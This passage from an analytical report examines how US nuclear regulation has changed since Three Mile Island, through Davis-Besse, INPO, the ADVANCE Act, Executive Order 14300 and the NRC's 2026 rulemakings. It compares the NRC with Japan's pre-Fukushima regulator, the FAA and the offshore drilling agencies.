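The Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations. The most radical was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who would answer to the President. It was unclear who was in charge during the accident, and the investigators thought divided leadership also managed the agency badly in normal times.

Other recommendations dealt with how the NRC worked:

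- It should set deadlines for resolving generic safety issues and review whether older plants needed to meet new standards.
- It should look for patterns in abnormal events at operating plants, and penalise companies that failed to report new safety information.
- Its inspectors should make major unannounced visits.
- It should resolve safety questions before a company made "major financial commitments" to construction.

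The last of these would have ruled out a "conditional" permit like Fermi's. The Kemeny Commission also wanted better training for operators and instruments that showed the actual position of valves.

The NRC had meanwhile commissioned its own inquiry, led by an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, and staffed partly by NRC employees. Its January 1980 report largely agreed with Kemeny's. It blamed management more than equipment, found that the NRC could not properly oversee operating plants, and also recommended a single administrator. The agreement carries some weight because NRC employees had helped to reach a conclusion that was unwelcome to their own agency.

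The two inquiries gave somewhat different impressions of the company that ran the plant. Babbitt wrote that technicians seemed to have understood within hours that the core had been uncovered, but that the information had not reached state officials, and he called for further investigation. Rogovin's group found the company's reports incomplete and sometimes late, but found no proof that anyone had deliberately withheld information.

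In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, Carter (1979) accepted nearly all the commission's recommendations but not the proposal for a single administrator. He proposed instead to strengthen the role of the NRC chairman, who would choose senior staff and take charge in an emergency. He gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsibility for emergency planning outside the plants, promised an advisory committee to monitor progress, and told the NRC to speed up a programme to station an inspector at every reactor site.

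Congress let the reorganisation take effect in 1980. The *Message of the President* that accompanied the plan said the chairman would direct the agency's daily work but remain subject to the commissioners' policy and oversight. GAO endorsed this compromise. The plan gave up some of the clarity that Kemeny wanted, but it kept five commissioners with fixed terms, whom a President eager for more reactors would have found harder to pressure than a single administrator.

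That possibility was realistic. In the same speech, Carter said that each nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day. The NRC had paused new licences to deal with its own problems, and he urged it to finish within six months so that licensing could resume. He did not ask for weaker safety rules, but pressure to build could now come from outside the regulator.

Carter also replaced the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, citing the Kemeny Commission's call for outside leadership. John Ahearne, an existing commissioner, took over temporarily. Carter's July 1980 *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman* named an outsider to the post, but Carnesale never took office. Hendrie returned as chairman for a few months in 1981, under President Reagan.

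### An inspectorate run by the industry

The Kemeny Commission doubted that obeying government rules was enough to make a plant safe, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities had already begun to do so by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO evaluates their plants and circulates warnings about problems. Nobody had circulated such warnings effectively after the Davis-Besse incident.

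Reactor owners had a strong common interest in one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also required them to share the cost of damage from an accident at another company's plant if the damage exceeded that plant's insurance.

INPO evaluates plants through peer review, using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. When GAO published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* in 1991, INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months. The teams judged plants against INPO's own objectives, which were broader and more demanding than the NRC's minimum requirements. INPO could not fine a company or shut a plant, so it relied on other means of persuasion.

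Embarrassment was one source of pressure on utilities. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of their peers. A poor grade can be humiliating even if the public never hears of it. Money was another source of pressure. INPO gave its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer sponsored by the utilities that covered damage to their property and the cost of replacement power. Jack Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Poor grades can also raise a member's premiums, and the insurer has good reason to take them seriously because it has to pay for a wrecked reactor.

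INPO kept its reports confidential. Its officials told GAO that utilities would be less candid if outsiders could read about their weaknesses, and that managers who feared criticism would aim to meet the rules instead of exceeding them. The argument is reasonable, but secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the industry to check whether the evaluations are rigorous.

The NRC's reliance on INPO also kept some safety warnings from the public. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. On about 12 occasions over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry, but the public could not read INPO's warnings. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notices even in such cases.

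In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though the NRC had done so to some extent in the past. In fiscal year 1981 NRC teams carried out ten special inspections of how well companies managed their plants. The following year the agency cut these to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC staff responsible for the inspections had joined some INPO visits and thought INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive than their own.

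That favourable judgement comes from people in a position to compare, but it doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented. American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced running constantly at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%. The NRC tightened its requirements over the same period and the operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

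Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that peer pressure worked best when a regulator backed it. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives soon left.

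The institute has since become an established partner of the regulator. The two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes the country's nuclear safety to other governments.

### Davis-Besse again

Davis-Besse had two more serious failures after the reforms. In 1979 the NRC had identified a weakness in the system that supplied water to the plant's steam generators and recommended an extra pump, but it gave the company time to study alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before the company installed the pump, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system. One of the NRC's special teams had inspected the plant's management in the summer of 1984 without detecting the danger. The agency replaced such management inspections with detailed examinations of the equipment.

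The other failure is a more direct test of whether the regulator still favoured the industry. In 2001 the NRC learned that tubes passing through the lids of similar reactors were cracking. It asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it, and the agency agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

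Workers inspecting the lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. If it had burst, the plant would have lost cooling water rapidly and had to rely on its emergency systems.

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency had based its decision largely on a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the company was supposed to provide reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed the findings and said the staff had based its decision on safety.

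The staff had estimated that the risk of running for a few more weeks was small, but they were considering cracks and did not know about the hole in the lid. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the lid's condition and past inspections. This deception explains much of the mistake, but not why the NRC shelved its order when it still lacked good evidence that the plant was safe. INPO's evaluations had also failed to prevent the corrosion, which had been developing for years.

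The Inspector General's finding supports the view that separation was not enough, but it does not show that the AEC's attitudes had survived for 27 years. An official with no duty or desire to help an industry grow can still hesitate to order a shutdown, particularly one that is certain to be costly when the danger is uncertain. Congress had removed the promotional mandate in 1974, but any regulator with the power to close a plant would still have to weigh the cost of closing it against the danger.

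## The view that a safety-only regulator is too cautious, and the return of promotional aims since 2024

After Three Mile Island, most critics thought the NRC was too lenient. Others, including nuclear start-ups, their investors and several think tanks, argue that it became far too strict. Ted Nordhaus, who runs one of those think tanks, the Breakthrough Institute, said in NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (2025) that the agency had historically "taken an extremely conservative view of its responsibility to safeguard public safety". Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have given these reformers much of what they wanted.

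### Why a safety regulator might demand too much

Reformers argue that everyone will blame the regulator if a licensed reactor melts down. If a safe reactor never gets built, nobody can point to a victim, even though people may breathe more pollution from the coal plant that keeps running in its place. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore ask for one more study or backup system, and a safety-only mandate gives them little reason to stop.

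A regulator that counts only radiation deaths would record a safety system as an improvement even if the delay from adding it caused more deaths than the system prevented. In a hypothetical case, a reactor would cause 0.1 deaths on average over its life and would replace a coal plant that causes one death a year. An extra safety system would halve the reactor's risk, preventing 0.05 deaths, but would delay its opening by a year. During that year the coal plant would cause one death, 20 times as many as the system would prevent.

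The result would reverse if the reactor replaced a source that caused almost no pollution, or if the engineers had badly underestimated the reactor's risk, as the NRC's staff did at Davis-Besse.

Trump made the reformers' case in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering the resulting economic and geopolitical harm. He also noted that other forms of energy carry risks, such as pollution.

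Davis-Besse doesn't fit this theory well, because the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had let the plant run largely to spare its owner money. But an agency could be too lenient with old plants and too strict with new ones. The owner of an existing reactor loses money every day it is shut and will complain loudly, whereas the people who would benefit from an unbuilt one mostly don't know they would, so they are less likely to complain.

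### Licensing time, fees and construction cost

Trump's main evidence was a fall in reactor approvals. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete. Since then, the NRC has authorised a fraction of that number, and only two of those have entered commercial operation.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the earlier period includes the NRC's first four years. Also, according to the order, the NRC authorised more reactors after 1978 than companies brought into operation, so a lack of permission can't fully explain why so few new plants opened.

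The complaint about delays has a firmer basis. Contested licence hearings often took years, as the NRC acknowledged in a release carried by Newsroom America, and they used to begin only after staff had finished their technical review. But Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank, says the NRC was already improving before Trump's reforms. She told Camacho (2026), for *How the NRC lost its independence*, that the White House had at first failed to realise this.

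The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a longer review costs them more, which is especially hard on a start-up with no reactor to sell yet. Trump went further in his order, writing that the agency's long timelines "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". He gave no evidence there that officials prolonged reviews to collect fees. But because applicants pay for the agency's delays, the agency has less financial reason to avoid them.

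Safety rules can also make a plant more expensive to build, for example by requiring thicker walls or forcing a redesign after construction has begun. The order told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding such redesigns. It did not estimate how much of a plant's cost comes from safety rules. An estimate would have to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of wages, loan interest and construction mistakes, which also raise costs.

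Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames the lack of new plants mainly on cheap natural gas and a shortage of financing. He told Camacho that Trump's reforms were an experiment to test whether overregulation was really the obstacle. If companies now build many reactors, it will be hard to tell whether the reforms were the reason, because they coincide with a surge in electricity demand, partly from AI data centres, and with $3 billion from Congress for demonstrations of advanced reactors.

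### The ADVANCE Act and the new mission statement

Congress passed the Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act, or ADVANCE Act, with support from both parties before Trump returned to office. President Biden signed it on 9 July 2024 as part of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-67* (2024). According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-182*, the committee behind the Senate bill wanted the country to compete in international markets and expected public funding for some licensing work to attract private investment.

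Section 501 gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement. The new version had to specify that licensing and regulation be "conducted in a manner that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. But Congress also told the agency to remain consistent with its older laws, including the duty to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Devanney's *The NRC's Mission Statement* reproduces both parts.

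On a narrow reading of "unnecessarily", Congress only told the NRC to stop wasting time and to drop requirements that do nothing for safety. On a broader reading, a requirement could also be unnecessary if it does too little for safety to justify its cost. The AEC's old duty to encourage private companies to take up nuclear power went further than either reading, because it gave officials a reason to want plants built.

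The NRC adopted a new mission statement in January 2025, and World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* prints both the old and new versions. The NRC's mission had been to license and regulate nuclear materials to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. It is now to protect public health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, through "efficient and reliable" regulation.

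Safety still comes first in the sentence, and the legal standard of adequate protection still applies even though the new wording omits that phrase. But the wording oddly treats deploying more reactors as a way to protect people, although it doesn't protect them from reactor hazards. That makes sense only if protection includes less pollution or a more secure energy supply, benefits the reformers wanted the agency to count.

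The Act also made practical changes that are easier to defend on safety grounds. It set a lower hourly fee for companies developing advanced reactors, required a faster procedure for some applications and helped the NRC recruit staff. A regulator with more staff can review applications faster and just as carefully. In *About the ADVANCE Act*, the NRC promises that safety and security "will always come first".

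### Executive Order 14300

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. The order set a national goal of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, while keeping the country's reputation for nuclear safety. It quoted the ADVANCE Act and said that "the NRC's mission shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Besides safety, health and the environment, the NRC must now consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors.

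Trump's order goes further than the Act. Congress had told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, whereas Trump told it to help nuclear power expand. The order is still subject to existing law, so the NRC can't lawfully license a reactor that lacks adequate protection, even if the country needs the electricity. It has more room to weigh benefits in the many decisions that the adequate protection requirement doesn't settle, such as how much evidence to demand or which accidents are too unlikely to consider.

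Trump also ordered the NRC to set binding deadlines of 18 months for deciding on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for an application to continue operating an existing one. Only a failure by the applicant may pause a deadline. Caps on hourly fees will enforce the deadlines by preventing the NRC from continuing to charge for a review that overruns.

The order requires the NRC to decide by the deadline, and the agency could refuse approval. But if its engineers still have doubts about a new design in the seventeenth month, it could either reject a project that might well be safe or approve it on the understanding that the company will resolve the doubts later. The AEC's commissioners chose the second option for the Fermi reactor in 1956. Deadlines do less harm if the agency has enough staff to meet them, but the same order required it to cut staff, except in some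 areas such as the licensing of new reactors. Nordhaus and Lyman, who agree on little else, both told NPR that shrinking the NRC would be counterproductive.

The agency also had to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18. At the start of 2026 it planned more than 75 rulemakings, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The deadline for proposals passed in February 2026, but the NRC did not propose many of the main rules until that summer.

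### Who controls the NRC

Congress designed the NRC to be hard for a president to control. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to one party, and the President may not fire them without cause, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains. For decades the NRC was also exempt from White House review of its rules, partly because the rules require specialist knowledge and mistakes could have very serious consequences.

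Trump ended that exemption in February 2025. The NRC must now send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Under the procedure NPR described that May, the commissioners would vote on a rule in private, and the White House would then have up to 90 days to review and change it. The public would see the votes only after the rule was final. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the two sides can't agree.

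On 13 June 2025 the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, to say that his position was terminated. Hanson called the firing illegal. In July Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, announced that she would resign, although she had long wanted the NRC to relax some safety standards and license reactors faster. She cited family reasons, but people who knew her told Camacho that she objected to the administration's control, felt passed over as chair or expected Trump to fire her.

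By February 2026 the NRC had lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year. Its new general counsel had come from the Energy Department, and an Energy Department adviser sat on the committee guiding its reform. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, told Camacho that the agency made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. Two people at the Energy Department said the administration's representative inside the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific matter.

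Two former NRC chairs from the Obama years have objected to the changes. Allison Macfarlane told NPR that they were "the end of the independence of the agency" and raised the risk of an accident. Steve Burns complained to Camacho that White House review had made the NRC's work less transparent. Lyman doubts that anyone at the White House has the technical knowledge to review reactor rules, and warns that the public can't tell how much political appointees have changed them.

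Supporters of the policy answer that voters elect the president to run the executive branch. An agency that no elected official controls can also make bad decisions, which voters have no direct way to correct. But White House review has not always served the reformers' aim of speed. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still under review in February 2026.

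Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, rejects the charge that the NRC has given up its judgement. At an energy conference in June, Nieh said the agency agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising on safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," Nieh said (Acharya, 2026).

That answer is partly reasonable, since Congress can properly tell a regulator to work faster. But critics question whether a commissioner can still refuse a reactor that the White House wants. Hanson's removal makes refusal riskier for the remaining commissioners, even if nobody mentions a particular reactor to them.

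### Reactors authorised by the Energy Department

Some new reactors can now start without an NRC licence because the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's development work, can authorise reactors for its own purposes. *US test reactors achieve milestones* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the department chose 11 projects for a Reactor Pilot Program in August 2025. Trump wanted at least three advanced reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. Four met that deadline, and a fifth, built by Oklo in Texas, reached criticality in August.

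The last of the four was Aalo-X in Idaho, which went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. In its announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) called this "yet another win for the American nuclear energy renaissance" and predicted a golden age for the industry. The same department had authorised the reactor and judged its safety.

Aalo-X reached criticality at "zero power", meaning that it produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm the physics of the core, but it shows little about how the reactor would cope with a loss of cooling, because fuel that has barely run gives off little heat from radioactive decay. Aalo's quick construction is good evidence that the slower process was not physically necessary, but the test can't show whether the skipped steps would have mattered at full power.

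The department also loosened its own standards. Over the autumn and winter of 2025 it cut hundreds of pages from its nuclear safety rules, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE rewrites nuclear safety rules under Trump White House, NPR reports* (2026). In January 2026 it dropped its requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Camacho reports that one purpose of this decision, according to a memo signed by the Energy Secretary, was to advance the department's discussions with the NRC about relaxing that agency's standards too.

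A company that wants to sell electricity from one of these designs still needs an NRC licence, but Trump's order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed. In September 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that an Energy Department adviser had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" the departments' work. Wright said he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the adviser had only proposed that both agencies conduct their reviews at the same time.

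The final rule of October 2026 is more cautious than the order. The NRC lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation by either department to show that a design can perform its safety functions. The applicant must identify how the earlier work satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any changes to the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions. After receiving 136 comments, the agency clarified that applicants still have to meet every requirement, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The agency also said it would evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

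It is sensible for the NRC to reuse good test data, which are no less accurate because the Energy Department collected them. It is harder to decide whether the NRC should also rely on the department's judgement that the data were sufficient. If NRC engineers accept that judgement without repeating the analysis, a promotional agency will in effect have made part of the safety finding. Burns wants to see what the NRC does with designs that the departments have already approved. A useful sign would be how often its engineers ask for new evidence or reject a conclusion that the Energy Department had accepted.

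### The other rules of 2026

The NRC completed a few rules in the autumn of 2026, while the broadest changes were still proposals.

| Rule | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reactor authorisations | Applicants may cite Energy or War Department approvals | Final; announced 22 October |
| Contested hearings | Hearings run alongside the staff's review, on fixed schedules | Final; announced 30 October |
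| Licensing, oversight and siting | Broad overhaul of reactor rules | Proposed in July |
| Radiation protection | Drops "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed in July |
| Further reactor rules | Earthquake design, control-room staffing, reporting and other subjects | Proposed in September |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Narrows the committee's reviews | Issued as a direct final rule in November; not yet in force |

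The July licensing proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It covers where companies may build reactors, which work counts as construction, how they may change a plant on their own initiative, and how they plan for emergencies. The September proposal would also make paperwork less demanding and match earthquake requirements more closely to the risk. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) also lists changes to how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission criticised the agency's reluctance to impose such requirements, so it matters a great deal whether the final version makes imposing them harder.

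The radiation proposal has caused the sharpest argument. Plants must now keep doses below fixed limits and as far below them as is reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA. The NRC would keep the limits, including the public limit of 100 millirem a year (roughly ten chest X-rays), but replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which precautions for workers become stricter as their likely doses approach the limit.

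ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation can cause harm and that the harm is proportional to the dose. The model predicts the same number of cancers whether 10,000 people receive one millirem each or 100 people receive 100 millirem each. Trump's order said the model lacked a sound scientific basis, but the American Institute of Physics reported that the NRC's proposal keeps it. This is awkward for the agency, because under that model every avoidable dose below the limit still does some expected harm. The NRC can defend dropping ALARA by arguing that the remaining harm is too small to justify the cost of reducing it, but that requires a judgement about costs as well as radiation.

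The industry's main complaint is that "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) has no fixed meaning. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, called ALARA a "moving target" in ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Nieh gave a similar reason: "We're just removing the ambiguity." The NRC expects actual doses to stay far below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is expensive for plants. Existing plants could also keep their present programmes.

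Lyman warned that some permitted doses could still rise within the overall cap, particularly those from radioactive material that plants release. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) also described increases in the dose limits for such releases. At a public meeting, an NRC official disputed one version of this criticism, saying that 25 millirem was only the level at which a company must report its releases, and that it would have to monitor them "down to zero". ASNT (2026), a society for testing specialists, reported the exchange and noted that the agency had refused requests for a longer comment period.

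Not everyone who supports reform supports how the NRC is carrying it out. In the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Greenwald welcomed many of the summer's proposals but asked for "guardrails" to protect the public. She urged the NRC to publish its staff's drafts and the commissioners' votes, and to explain the role of its steering committee. Outsiders could then compare what the engineers recommended with what came back from the White House, to check the agency's assurance that it still judges safety independently.

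Trump's order also led to the November rule, which focuses the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on new designs and major safety issues. The order directed the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum that the law requires. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The rule is a direct final rule, so it takes effect 75 days after publication, without a separate proposal, unless the NRC receives significant objections. The public can comment until 17 December, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026).

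According to Gayed, the rule would also end the committee's compulsory review of licence renewals. It makes sense for the committee to spend more of its limited time on designs that nobody has run before. But renewals concern ageing plants, where the danger often comes from wear in familiar equipment, such as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse.

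## Whether a regulator's mandate affects safety: Japan, the FAA and offshore drilling

In 1974 Congress removed US nuclear regulators' duty to promote nuclear power, and since 2024 Congress and President Trump have partly reversed that. How much either change matters depends on whether a legal mandate alters what a regulator's staff do. The history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission isn't enough to settle this, because the agency had no mandate to promote nuclear power when it let the Davis-Besse plant run with a corroded reactor lid.

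Three other agencies offer more evidence. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The FAA lost part of its duty to promote aviation in 1996. The US Interior Department broke up its offshore drilling agency after an oil rig exploded in 2010.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Workers could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

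Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 accident, Japan's parliament appointed ten people from outside the bureaucracy to investigate, and they interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade".

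After TEPCO began building the plant in 1967, researchers repeatedly warned that a tsunami could be higher than the designers had assumed. From 2006 both TEPCO and NISA knew that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA did not order TEPCO to act. It also kept no records of its evaluations and published nothing about them, so outsiders had no chance to object. NISA relied on a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to estimate the height of tsunamis. The commission found that power companies had been improperly involved in choosing this method and that NISA had not checked whether it was valid.

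NISA was just as lenient about earthquakes. After the government tightened its guidelines in 2006, NISA told the companies to check their plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA tacitly accepted the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not made any of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down.

In another case, NISA told the companies that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its main backup generators. It then asked them to write the justification for that decision. NISA failed to answer several requests for the evidence, and the commission got it only by using its legal power to demand documents.

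These findings fit the theory that a regulator inside a promotional ministry will neglect safety. But the commission treated NISA's place in the ministry as an aggravating factor, not the only cause. NISA also lacked expertise, and the power companies lobbied hard through their trade federation. Regulators and companies had told the public for years that nuclear power was safe. A strict new rule would have suggested that the existing reactors were not safe enough, which could have helped opponents who sued to close them. A regulator without a promotional mandate could have the same motive to avoid such a rule, because any agency that has licensed a plant may be reluctant to admit it was wrong.

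The Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that did not answer to the ministry, also let a nuclear project's prospects influence its work on safety. In 2006 it began to review Japan's guidelines for nuclear emergencies, but it worried that new precautions would alarm people living near the plants and strengthen opposition to a project to use plutonium fuel.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, instead traced the disaster in his foreword to "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", such as a reluctance to question authority. If he was right, moving the regulator to another ministry would achieve little. But his explanation is hard to test, and American regulators also put off costly safety measures at Davis-Besse. In its formal conclusions, the inquiry blamed organisations and rules.

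The commission recommended a regulator independent of the companies, politicians and the government's promotional bodies. It would have to publish minutes of its meetings with all three, and its staff could not return to the ministries they had come from. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Ministry of the Environment. This removed the direct link to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But the inquiry had warned that "changing the names of institutions will not solve the problems", and a new regulator would still need its own experts to challenge the companies' calculations.

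### A treaty that already required separation

Japan had long been a party to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which requires each country to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty also requires governments to give the regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff.

The treaty relies on peer pressure. Governments report on what they have done, and the other members discuss the reports at meetings no more than three years apart. The separation clause refers to functions and does not say that the regulator must be in a different ministry, so it was possible to argue that an agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry was separate enough.

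The United States is also a member, and since May 2025 Executive Order 14300 has made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission. The clause is written for cases where promotion is another body's job, and it does not expressly cover a government that makes promotion an aim of the regulator itself.

### What Congress changed at the FAA in 1996

The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote both aviation safety and the growth of aviation. In May 1996 ValuJet flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, according to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* In June Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency a single primary mission, "safety and only safety". According to the Congressional Record, Senator Olympia Snowe,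 who had introduced a bill to do this, told the Senate that October that the final version would settle the matter "once and for all".

The section of U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 264* (1996) that made the change is titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but its edits were smaller than the title suggests.

| Subject | Before October 1996 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | No ranking | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
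| Aim of regulating air commerce | To promote "its development and safety" | To promote safety |
| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |

Ranking safety first mattered because it gave officials a rule for when their aims conflicted. But the FAA still had to encourage aviation, and it is hard to think of a decision that "promoting" would allow and "encouraging" would not. That duty is still in the law, as PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §40104* shows.

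Congress did not expect much to change at the FAA. The negotiators who settled the final text wrote in their congressional report that they were responding to "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict, not requiring changes to the agency's organisation or functions. Peña and Snowe, by contrast, had described the conflict as real.

Congress later added promotional duties elsewhere. Since 5 October 2018, the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* (2019) has required the Secretary of Transportation to "facilitate and vigorously defend" American aerospace approvals abroad. The Lion Air crash came 24 days later. Although the duty belongs to the Secretary rather than the head of the FAA, the FAA is part of the Secretary's department. The same law also required the FAA to study how to get American products accepted abroad sooner, which led to its *Report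 on Federal Aviation Administration's Leadership Abroad* (2021).

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, safety had been its highest legal priority for two decades. Yet the agency had let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA engineers did not understand how powerful the system had become. A better-worded mandate was not enough to prevent these failures.

Mandates may still matter. An agency concerned only with safety could also have lost track of MCAS if it had received the same incomplete information, but a wish to help the industry more plausibly influenced decisions in which the FAA weighed cost against safety, such as letting Boeing keep the old cockpit warning system. The rules allowed such exceptions, however, so even this decision doesn't prove that the FAA was favouring the industry.

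The MAX is also a poor test of whether removing a regulator's promotional mandate improves safety, because Congress had removed so little of the FAA's. It had changed a few phrases and left the organisation alone, whereas in 1974 it gave the nuclear regulators new commissioners and their own research office. Even if the FAA reform failed, that would not discredit a more thorough one.

### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

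The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a more direct conflict of interest than the FAA. From 1982, this agency within the Interior Department leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In one lease sale in 2008, which included the site of the well that later blew out, companies bid $3.7 billion.

On 20 April 2010, that well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 men, and nearly four million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. Reports prepared for MMS had warned several times that blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, were unreliable.

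Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Congress that MMS largely saw itself as the industry's partner. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, she noted that MMS had given a safety award to Transocean, the rig's owner. One award is weak evidence, since a company can have a good safety record before a terrible accident.

The Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of MMS in May 2010, within weeks of the explosion. One new office took over revenue collection. By October 2011 the rest had become two bureaus, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) for safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* notes that no statute created the three bodies. The break-up was therefore quick to carry out and easy to undo.

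On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, put leasing and safety back under one agency, the new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The order says that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed "operational failures by companies and operators", and that the stricter drilling rules adopted since then remain in force.

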